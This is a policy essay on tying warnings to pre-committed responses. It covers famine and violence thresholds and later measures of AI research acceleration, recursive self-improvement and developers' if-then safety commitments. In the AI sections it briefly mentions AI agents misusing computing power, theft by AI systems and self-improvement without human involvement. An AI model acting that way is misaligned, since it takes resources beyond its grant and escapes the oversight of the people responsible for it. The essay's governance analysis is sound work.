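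A better safeguard is to reserve part of the money for cases that the index misses. If field staff find hungry families when the model shows no drought, a small committee could release the reserve within a few days. Relying on human judgement again could allow delay and pressure, since governments have disputed even formal famine classifications. Malawi's farmers could also take their evidence to the committee before November.

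### Why violence is harder

Floods and droughts have several features that make automatic action workable, and political violence lacks most of them:

| | River flood | Drought | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people know it has begun | A gauge shows the water level | Rain and vegetation fall below normal | They argue over which incident counts |
| Time to act | Usually days | Usually months | Anything from hours to years |
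| What to do | Cash, animal feed, evacuation | Cash, food, water | Mediation, sanctions or police, each with opponents |
| Cost of a false alarm | Families receive money they did not strictly need | The same | The accused may retaliate, or the response may provoke violence |

Better data would help only with the first two rows. Even if a forecaster knew that killings would begin in 30 days, officials would still disagree about whether to threaten the president or negotiate with him. Their response could also provoke him, a risk that officials sending cash before floods in Bangladesh did not face.

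Some organisations have therefore arranged money in advance but left people to decide whether to release it. The Start Fund, a pool of money shared by aid organisations, accepts alerts about expected crises, including violence around elections. Each alert automatically prompts a review, in which a committee of members decides whether to respond. Because the money is already available, the fund aims to choose projects within 72 hours of the alert. The projects mostly help people cope with violence, for example by preparing medical care or shelter, and leave its political causes to others.

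Kenya took CEWARN's methods further, using monitors and peace committees to respond to election violence across almost the whole country. It also adopted a peace policy that officials expected would give the system a regular budget. But Reynolds and Wepundi heard that the government's own responses still tended to come after violence and to rely on police and soldiers. Paying for monitors had improved Kenya's warnings, but mediators still lacked the readily available resources that the police had.

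The invented government could combine the two approaches by making the payment automatic but letting the foreign minister decide whether it is used. When the embassy reports armed drilling in two districts on 23 August, $1 million goes at once to the regional organisation, whose lawyers have already approved the mediator's contract. The minister still has until 10 September to approve or refuse the mediation. If he refuses, the money is returned, and the government has spent little more on the false alarm than the cost of the transfer. If he approves it on the last day, the mediator can start on 1 October, six weeks before the vote.

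## How a fixed link changes the behaviour of those involved

In the invented election, an embassy report of armed drilling in two districts now releases $1 million the same day and gives the foreign minister 18 days to decide on mediation. People therefore have much more reason to influence the report than when it was only an alert that officials could file without acting on it. An ambassador who has wanted a mediator since June may describe farm tools as weapons. The party leaders may move the drilling indoors or keep embassy staff out of the districts. A minister who dislikes the idea of mediation may decide that marching with machetes isn't drilling.

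Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the 1970s that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will try to influence it. A government that ties warnings to responses should therefore expect its warnings to change.

### Warning too much or too little

The Genocide Prevention Task Force saw pressures both to warn too much and to warn too little. According to its chapter on the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's website, people whose job is to warn have an incentive to "overwarn" because nobody can then accuse them of missing a crisis, but this makes their warnings easier to discount. Other officials hold warnings back because they don't like reporting bad news or admitting that a current policy is failing.

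A simple calculation shows how a fixed link can turn one problem into the other. Suppose an analyst cares only about blame. Missing a mass killing would bring her M units of blame and a false alarm would bring F. If p is the probability of the killing, she protects herself by warning when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (M + F)

If nobody acts on an analyst's warnings, a false alarm does her little harm. If a missed event is 19 times as bad for her as a false alarm, she warns whenever the probability is above 5%. But if each warning obliges the deputies to meet, they may resent needless meetings so much that a false alarm becomes as bad for her as a miss. She then stays silent until the probability passes 50%. In the earlier example of a mass killing, the medium step became the best choice at about 26%, so she would warn much too early in the first case and much too late in the second.

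A warner who gains from the response is tempted to warn too readily. Brante and colleagues point out that some non-governmental organisations earn money from services that people need most when a conflict escalates. Others need the host government's permission to work and are careful about criticising it.

The best evidence on how officials warn suggests that silence and vagueness are serious problems. *Warning about War* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) studied three states and three international organisations, and looked closely at warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. Its concluding chapter, *When Are Warnings Heeded and What Can Warners Do?*, argues that earlier research counted too many warnings and exaggerated how persuasive they were. Most of the analysis that governments received was not presented as a warning, or hedged the warning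 heavily, or buried it in routine reporting. Some of what people call the warning-response gap may therefore be a shortage of clear warnings.

Hedging can be honest, since early evidence is usually thin, but Brante and colleagues describe analysts who also hedge to avoid having their warnings rejected. All the European Union's member states must normally accept a warning before the EU can respond. Analysts who have seen their warnings rejected learn to wait until events make them certain, or to choose words that no government will object to.

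Meyer and his co-authors find that six factors do most to decide whether a warning persuades anyone:

- how hard the case is to diagnose
- how much the recipients have at stake politically in the country
- the ability and credibility of the person warning from inside government
- whether a few highly credible outsiders, such as journalists or NGO staff, take up the case
- how many other issues compete for attention
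- the policy biases that recipients already have

A fixed link helps most with competition for attention, because the meeting takes place however busy officials are. It does not make the case easier to diagnose. Existing policies are also hard to overcome. *Inside-Up Warnings within States and International Organisations* (2019), another chapter of the book, finds that existing policies affected warnings even in governments and organisations clearly committed to prevention.

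### Paying for honest forecasts

One safeguard is to assign the forecast to assessors who neither carry out the policy nor answer to those who do. Brante and colleagues proposed a small warning staff of senior analysts who no longer need to protect a track record and could therefore raise signals too weak for their colleagues to risk reporting.

A government can also score forecasts in a way that makes honesty the best strategy. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a lower score is better. Suppose an analyst believes the probability is 40%. If she reports 40%, her expected score is 0.24. If she exaggerates to 70% or plays the danger down to 10%, it rises to 0.33.

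Scoring forecasts works best when there are many outcomes, and new mass killings are so rare that a government might need decades to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. It could score forecasts of more common events, such as riots or failed ceasefires, but an analyst who predicts those well may be no better than others at predicting mass killings.

According to Brante and colleagues, leaders often trust a close political adviser, whose biases they know, more than a neutral analyst. An independent assessor may therefore be more honest but less influential. This matters less when the forecast automatically triggers the meeting, but the minister will still listen to his adviser at the meeting.

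### Staying just below the line

The invented government's menu calls for a further step if attacks kill ten people in a week. A party leader who knows this can tell his followers to stop at nine deaths, or to burn houses and leave the owners alive. This is a partial success if they would otherwise have killed thirty, but he has also learned how much violence the foreign government will tolerate.

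A fixed link may also give other parties a reason to want the threshold crossed. Brante and colleagues warn that preventive action in one country can suggest to groups elsewhere that Western intervention is predictable and that they can provoke it. If a tenth death triggers a foreign police mission, an opposition leader who expects to lose the election but would gain from the mission has a reason to provoke that death.

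Keeping the exact number private makes both kinds of calculation harder. A leader who doesn't know whether the limit is three deaths or ten has to stay further away from it. But a secret limit deters less precisely, and the former American officials the museum interviewed about sanctions wanted the triggers to be communicated clearly. Officials can also move a secret threshold after someone has crossed it. The government could publish what conduct it will punish, such as organising attacks on civilians, and give the number to a parliamentary committee that can check later whether anyone changed it.

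Using several indicators makes evasion harder without secrecy. Suppose each of three indicators catches 80% of real crises and wrongly flags 10% of other cases, and their errors are unrelated. What the government gains depends on how it combines them:

| Rule for triggering | Real crises caught | Other cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 27.1% |
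| All three | 51.2% | 0.1% |
| At least two of three | 89.6% | 2.8% |

Requiring at least two of three indicators to cross their thresholds produces fewer false alarms and fewer missed crises than relying on one, and a leader has to suppress two signs to avoid triggering the response. But the government has to pay for three sets of data, and the gain shrinks if the indicators' errors are related. It can disappear if one army controls the roads to all the data collection sites.

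### Sudan and the famine threshold

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, has both strengths and weaknesses of this kind. UN agencies, aid organisations and governments use it to rank hunger in five phases. An area reaches the last one, famine, when it meets three conditions:

- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children are acutely malnourished
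- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease

Analysts with solid data on only two of the three criteria can still classify a famine if other evidence suggests that the area has probably met the third. A committee of independent experts reviews the finding.

A famine classification doesn't legally oblige anyone to act, but donors pay attention to it, as they did in Somalia in 2011. It also embarrasses whoever controls the area. In August 2024 the IPC reported famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan's North Darfur. On 23 December, the day before the IPC reported that the famine had spread, Sudan's government suspended its participation in the system. *Sudan drops out of hunger-monitor system on eve of famine report* (Abdelaziz, McNeill and colleagues, Reuters, 2024) quotes a letter in which the agriculture minister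 accused the IPC of "issuing unreliable reports that undermine Sudan's sovereignty and dignity".

The IPC still published its finding of famine in five areas, including Zamzam and two other camps. According to International IDEA (2024), it expected famine to reach five more areas by May 2025. It also projected that 24.6 million people, nearly half the population, would face high levels of acute food insecurity. The government rejected the finding as speculative, complained of a lack of field data, and said the IPC should have consulted a government team first, according to JURIST's *Sudan rejects IPC famine report backed by UN* (2024).

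The complaint about data had some basis, since war had made surveys difficult. But UN experts had accused the warring parties, including the army-led government, of obstructing humanitarian access. The IPC could classify famine only where it had reliable data, so an armed group could avoid a famine finding by keeping surveyors out, without doing anything to reduce hunger.

Because the IPC was independent, it could publish over the Sudanese government's objection, and it continued to do so. In November 2025 it reported famine in El Fasher, the besieged capital of North Darfur, and in Kadugli, further south. But it lost the cooperation of a government whose permission aid convoys often needed, and aid groups told Reuters they feared the government's withdrawal from the IPC would undermine their work. Giving the government a veto would have avoided the dispute, but then hardly anyone would have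 trusted a finding of no famine.

Designers can reduce the reward for hiding data by making a loss of access trigger a review. For example, if surveyors could not enter a district for six weeks, officials would meet as though the last indicator had worsened. This would cause some unnecessary meetings, because floods and fighting also close roads.

Donors dispute classifications too. In the same week as Sudan's withdrawal, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the American government funded, withdrew a warning about northern Gaza after the American ambassador to Israel criticised it for using outdated population figures. People were leaving the area quickly, so his criticism may have been valid. But outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from political pressure when the objection comes from the government that pays for the forecast.

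### Choosing another word

People who must respond when a threshold is met can avoid doing so by deciding that events have not met it. The EU's old watch-list allowed similar avoidance even before a crisis began, because every member state had to approve the list and any of them could keep a country off it. Other countries moved up the list for reasons unrelated to their risk. Brante and colleagues report that the list grew to more than 40 countries and that officials turned to informal lists instead.

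During the Rwandan genocide, American officials argued over whether to call the killing genocide. The declassified papers collected by Ferroggiaro (2001) for the National Security Archive include a Pentagon discussion paper of 1 May 1994, more than three weeks into the killing. It advised caution because a "Genocide finding could commit" the government to "do something". On 16 May a State Department lawyer found "little question" that acts of genocide had occurred. Five days later Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, authorised officials to say that "acts of genocide have occurred", although an earlier memo had sought approval to say simply that genocide had occurred. He did not publicly call it genocide until 10 June.

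Senior State Department officials concluded that neither wording created a legal obligation. Alan Kreczko, a White House legal adviser, agreed in an email of 26 May reported by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), but added that a finding of genocide would "increase political pressure to do something about it". Officials hesitated this long over a word with no legal consequences, so they would probably have resisted it harder if it had obliged them to send troops.

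### The red line in Syria

President Obama's warning to Syria is the best-known recent case of a public threshold in foreign policy. On 20 August 2012 he told reporters that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said this would change his calculus and that there would be "enormous consequences". The remark about his calculus committed him only to a review, but most listeners understood it as a promise of military action.

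| Date | What happened | What the US government did |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2013 | American agencies judge, with varying confidence, that Syria has used sarin on a small scale | Asks for firmer proof |
| 13 June 2013 | The agencies now have high confidence and estimate 100 to 150 deaths | Says the calculus has changed and promises military support to the opposition |
| 21 August 2013 | Rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, outside Damascus; Washington counts 1,429 dead | Prepares missile strikes |
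| 31 August 2013 | Two days earlier, Britain's parliament has voted against joining in | Obama decides to strike but asks Congress to vote first |
| 9–10 September 2013 | John Kerry, the secretary of state, remarks that Syria could avoid a strike by giving up its weapons; Russia takes up the idea and Syria accepts | Obama asks Congress to delay the vote |
| 14 September 2013 | The United States and Russia agree that Syria's chemical weapons must be gone by mid-2014 | Keeps the threat of force in reserve |

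The threshold was not quantified, so it was open to argument whether the small attacks of early 2013 had crossed it. It also had no standard of proof, agreed response or deadline. The administration had not secured authority from Congress or agreement from allies, and only after Ghouta did it discover how little support it had. On 4 September Obama told reporters in Stockholm, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." He was referring to the international ban on chemical weapons, but the remark also shifted responsibility for the threat away from him.

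Critics, including two of Obama's defence secretaries, Leon Panetta and Chuck Hagel, thought the episode had damaged American credibility. They argued that a threat deters only people who expect the speaker to carry it out, so a president who draws a line and doesn't strike when an enemy crosses it weakens his next threat. Syria's later conduct partly supports this. Its forces used chlorine as a weapon from 2014, and in April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) held the government responsible.

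Obama's defenders answer that the threat of a strike achieved more than a strike could have. Syria joined the treaty banning chemical weapons and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. A limited strike would not have removed the stock, since bombing the depots risked releasing the gas. President Trump did strike a Syrian airbase with 59 cruise missiles after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun, and a year later another chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma.

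Researchers disagree about how much a country's past behaviour affects its credibility. The political scientist Daryl Press studied crises from the 1930s to the 1960s. He concluded in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and hardly at all by its record. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, however, found in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

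The two views are partly about different events, the warning of August 2012 and the threat of September 2013. The warning was meant to prevent the use of chemical weapons, and it failed. The threat did get most of the stockpile out of Syria, though inspectors never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete. Whatever happened to Obama's reputation, the deal deserves more credit than its critics gave it, because the chemicals that left could not be used in later attacks.

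### Making officials explain a departure

A recorded explanation would have required Obama to state in April 2013 what proof he would accept, who would judge it and by when. He would still have been free not to strike, but stating those terms might have exposed the lack of support in Congress four months before Ghouta. Christopher's lawyers would have had to write down why "acts of genocide" was the more accurate phrase.

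Public explanations can do harm. If officials had said that small attacks do not justify a strike, Syria's commanders would have learned how much they could get away with, and a full account of the evidence could have exposed the agencies' sources. A confidential explanation to a legislative committee avoids much of this harm but puts less pressure on the president. In either case, officials may reuse the same stock paragraph about complex circumstances every time. A committee could reject any explanation that does not specify what evidence would change the decision.

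Letting outsiders certify that someone has crossed the line deals with evasion more directly, but it takes time. UN inspectors were already in Damascus when the rockets hit Ghouta, yet they took 26 days, until 16 September, to report that sarin had been used. Their mandate did not allow them to say who had used it.

Christoph Meyer, quoted in King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), hopes that clearer warnings will make it possible to hold decision-makers accountable for rejecting trustworthy ones. Having officials explain why they rejected a warning would help, provided the warning was clear, because they can easily justify ignoring a hedged sentence deep in a report.

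### Binding rules or discretion

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a government may do better by committing in advance to how it will act. A government that wants to deter an attack needs its enemy to believe that it will retaliate. Once the attack has happened, retaliation is expensive and cannot undo the harm. A government that is still free to choose may then prefer to do nothing, and an enemy who foresees this will attack.

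Suppose an attack does a government 200 units of harm and retaliating adds another 50. If the government can choose whether to retaliate, the enemy expects it not to and attacks with a probability of 60%, for an expected loss of 120. A binding rule to retaliate raises the loss from each attack to 250 but makes attacks less likely. The rule reduces the expected loss only if it brings the probability of attack below 48%. If the probability falls to 20%, the expected loss is 50. If it falls only to 55%, because the enemy is desperate or doesn't believe the government will follow the rule, the expected loss is 137.5, which is worse than having no rule.

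A strict rule would also have prevented Obama from considering the September deal, because the strikes would already have begun. Yet Syria probably accepted the deal because a strike looked likely. A rule can leave room for a deal and maintain the threat by letting leaders postpone the response in return for something specific, such as an inventory of weapons within a week, and by restoring the original deadline if the other side fails to deliver.

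Rules can also constrain one choice but not the alternative. On 3 May 1994, during the killing in Rwanda, the Clinton administration issued a directive with criteria that had to be met before the United States took part in a peacekeeping operation. No matching list required officials to justify staying out. A balanced rule would require them to justify either decision.

Even a binding rule leaves governments some discretion, because they can rewrite it, as some AI developers have done with their safety commitments. Delaying when changes take effect makes this discretion harder to abuse. If a change to a threshold takes effect only after 90 days, a minister cannot raise it from ten deaths to twenty in the week of the tenth death. He can still depart from the rule that week if he gives his reasons in writing. If ministers do so in eight cases out of ten, either the threshold is too low or they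 are evading it, and the committee can use their written reasons to work out which.

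## Which signs of AI acceleration could serve as triggers

Governments have no agreed measure of when AI development is speeding up. They have several competing ones, many of which AI companies produce about themselves. A threshold of ten deaths in a week, by contrast, gives officials something to count, even if they disagree about which deaths to include.

An AI acceleration warning claims that AI progress is speeding up, especially because AI systems now do part of the research that leads to better AI systems. A trigger could measure any of three parts of that claim:

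- Capability is how difficult a piece of research work AI can do.
- AI's share of research is how much of a developer's research AI actually does.
- Speed is how much faster new models improve as a result.

What AI can do, how much of the research it does, and how fast models improve can each change without the others. A company may have a model that can run a week-long experiment but give the work to people because it doesn't trust the model's results. If it later hands half its experiments to the model, but a shortage of chips still limits how many it can run, AI's share of the work jumps while models improve hardly any faster. Models can also improve faster because the company bought more chips.

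### Degrees of recursive self-improvement

Governments worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Definitions of the term differ widely. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* applies it to the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. By that definition, it has already begun. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor without human intervention.

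Most current practice lies between these definitions. At the low end, people choose the research questions and use AI to write code or monitor experiments. Further up, AI runs whole projects while people supervise. In the full form, AI would also choose the questions, judge the results and train the next model.

In October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was still nearer the low end. Its staff told METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar account. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that its pretraining researchers, who worked on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra,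 the company's September model. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a series on how to tell routine AI-assisted development from true recursive self-improvement. In the first part, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson also asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. This is a sensible question because one company might use a model only to suggest code while another lets the same model start training runs.

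Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, propose two more definite lines, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants:

| Threshold | Definition | What developers should have in place by then |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates most internal research | Giving up AI agents would cost a company more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | A thorough understanding of how its systems are trained and tested for safety; tools to detect agents misusing computing power |
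| AI can dramatically accelerate dangerous capabilities | Within about a year, AI could reach the ability to kill tens of millions, with less than 100 times the computing power of a leading training run and a handful of people with generic skills | Rapid disclosure of catastrophic risks to the home government; security against theft by people or AI systems |

Clymer and colleagues call the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They propose no metric for the second threshold, because even a developer that sees its progress slowing may not know whether the slowdown will last.

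The first threshold could become a trigger more easily, since a company can ask its staff about the trade. OpenAI has already asked its researchers a similar question: what would they give up to keep the best coding agents for three months? The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, not far short of half. But a hypothetical choice is a poor measure of lost productivity, and researchers who like their tools may exaggerate.

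### What AI can do

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of capability. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take on them. A model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds at about half the tasks that take a person four hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

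In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. A 40-hour trigger would have been useless, because the test could not have shown that a model had reached it. In June METR published three scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and did not consider them robust. Whoever writes a trigger would have to decide in advance which kind of score counts.

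METR has since added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented results for publicly available models on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some kinds of work but did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. A long horizon on software tasks is therefore weak evidence that AI can choose what to research next.

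The time-horizon scale can also mislead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks get barely harder for AI as the time humans need for them rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

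The human times are uncertain too, because some tasks had only a few successful human attempts or none. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. Horizons have lately doubled about every four months, so an error of that size would set off a fixed-threshold trigger nearly five months early or late. A trigger based on the rate of doubling would avoid most of this error, but it would give a later warning because analysts need results from several successive models to see the rate change.

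The British government's AI Security Institute measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. Doubling every five months makes the length grow 5.3-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold when it doubles every eight months.

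The institute doesn't sell AI, so it has less reason than a developer to make the figures look good or harmless. But hacking is only one skill. Models trained on more security problems could get much better at it and still be poor at designing experiments.

OpenAI has proposed a measure that can be taken earlier in development. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and developers could compare it before the further training that turns a model into a useful assistant. However, thezvi points out in the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a trigger based on perplexity would have missed it. Companies are also hard to compare because scores depend on how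 each developer divides text into units and which text it uses for the test.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it carries the work forward under human supervision. The share was below 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Anthropic published the August figure in mid-September, a delay of only a few weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027.

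A measure like this could give early warning, because a company has to hand research over to AI before the handover can speed up progress. But Anthropic decides what counts as leading, and it used its own models for the ratings. If a reading of 25% triggered a government review, the company would have a reason to count a project as AI-led only if no human had touched the code. The index can also rise because AI leads many small projects that nobody would have bothered with before.

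OpenAI instead reports how often its agents succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

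OpenAI cautions that part of the increase may come from a change in the tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If 26% of delegated tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the routine share to 72%, the rate doubles to 46% although the agents have not improved. OpenAI could rule this out by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks.

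Spending is easier to count. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. But spending is the weakest sign of the group, because a researcher can spend that much on agents that produce nothing useful.

### How fast the models improve

Governments care most about the speed of progress, because it determines how long they have to prepare. Anthropic's test is whether AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration in progress. In its September 2026 system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, the company judged that this had not happened.

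METR then published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, after studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff between 12 August and 29 October. The assessment uses the company's own index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

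Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. That share matters because Anthropic's test counts only the acceleration that AI caused. If total speed rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the speed to 1.72, short of two. With the same share, total speed would have to exceed 2.25 for AI alone to push it past two, and 2.25 is well inside METR's confidence interval. If the true total is 2.8, AI alone has raised the speed to 2.44.

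People who saw the same evidence drew different conclusions. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed a line its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk. This finding came 16 weeks after that date.

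The estimate also depends on which models it includes. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, while METR got 1.9 because it included newer models that the company had not released. Someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once in early 2026 and otherwise continued at the same speed. Outsiders therefore depend on the company for the most important data.

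Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger. He may be right, but a government could hardly base a trigger on evidence it is not allowed to see.

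METR thought the figure might be too high, both because the index mostly measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

Staff estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size and question framing.

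Both figures could be true. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a project takes 50 days of coding and 50 days of other work, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast. The project then takes about 54 days instead of 100, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed, because the other 50 days of work would remain.

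Measures of speed also take the longest to obtain. Suppose a benchmark index normally rises by one point a month and the rate doubles to two, but scores vary by up to three points for unrelated reasons. Analysts would need more than three months to be fairly sure that the rate had changed. If an outside assessment then took 11 weeks, as METR's did, the index would have risen by about 11 points before anyone published a finding, which is nearly a year's progress at the old rate.

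### When the signs disagree

Suppose a government had agreed at the start of 2026 to hold a review when AI acceleration became likely, and had set one threshold for each part of the claim. This example uses invented thresholds and real readings.

| Sign | Threshold | Reading | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model's time horizon reaches 16 hours | Met in May 2026 | The horizon was at the limit of what METR could measure |
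| AI's share of research | AI leads a quarter of a major developer's research | Met in mid-September, when Anthropic published its figure of 26% | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Speed | AI has caused a sustained twofold acceleration | Not met in September, disputed in November | Nobody knows AI's share of the acceleration precisely |

A rule requiring any one sign would have started the review in May. Requiring two would have started it in September, and requiring all three might not have started it by the end of November. The first two rules differ by about four months, long enough for METR's time horizons to double once at the recent rate.

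With the three unrelated indicators in the earlier example, the two-sign rule missed more real crises than the one-sign rule but wrongly flagged only 2.8% of cases without a crisis, against 27.1%. AI measures are unlikely to be as independent as those indicators. Time horizons and Anthropic's index both favour tasks that a computer can check, so a developer that concentrated its training on such tasks could raise both without getting much better at research. If a shared cause like this set off two signs in 5% of the cases without real acceleration, and the rest behaved as before, the two-sign rule would wrongly flag 7.7% of cases without real acceleration, almost three times as many as before, while the one-sign rule's rate would rise only from 27.1% to 30.7%.

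A government can recover some of the lost protection by requiring the two signs to come from different organisations and measure different things. The AI Security Institute's cyber tasks and Anthropic's automation index would be a better pair than two benchmark scores, because one company's training methods or its definition of leading a project would be less likely to explain an increase in both.

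Since an unnecessary review uses few resources, one sign is enough to start it, even if about three in ten quiet periods produce a false alarm. For a step that would cost developers or taxpayers a lot of money, it is more reasonable to require at least two signs from different organisations. In 2026, this arrangement would have started a review in May and put more expensive steps on the agenda in September.

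### Waiting for proof

Sceptics doubt that AI's growing role in research has sped up progress at all. In September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that a take-off was not imminent. Two months later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compared forecasts with new data from inside OpenAI and Google. He found that from June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks, while real work is messy.

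OpenAI's own reports partly support him. In the September edition of *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern" but said it expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agent activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the November activity figures do not independently establish faster scientific progress.

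Naam measured reliability on real tasks, using little if any data from Anthropic because the company had not published enough detail. METR measured growth in benchmark scores, and only at Anthropic. A company's models could improve twice as fast on benchmarks and still fail often at ordinary research work. But the stronger claim, that AI has not sped up progress anywhere, became hard to defend after METR's report, because a sceptic would have to argue that benchmark gains at Anthropic don't count as progress or that METR was wrong about their main cause.

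The reason to act before the sceptics are satisfied is that preparation takes a long time. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the safety practices they consider necessary would take more than two years to put in place. If progress really has doubled in speed, AI will change as much during two years of preparation as it previously would have in four. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. In November, Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that recursive self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

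thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, concludes that a plan which assumes the decisive events will come after 2027 is a bad plan. He thinks the same of a plan that fails if they take longer, and he worries that some people are now overreacting. A government can allow for both possibilities by starting its review on the first sign and setting the date of the next one before the meeting ends. The next METR assessment, or a year of OpenAI's results on a fixed set of tasks, might show that Naam was right. If so, officials can drop the costlier options before they have paid for them.

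## Steps AI developers have tied to thresholds

AI companies produce many of these measures themselves, and several have promised to act on the results. They promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will have a certain protection in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading developers soon wrote their own.

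An if-then commitment has four parts. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. An evaluation tests whether a model has that ability. A required safeguard is what the company must do if the model has it, and an internal decision-maker accepts or rejects the result. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

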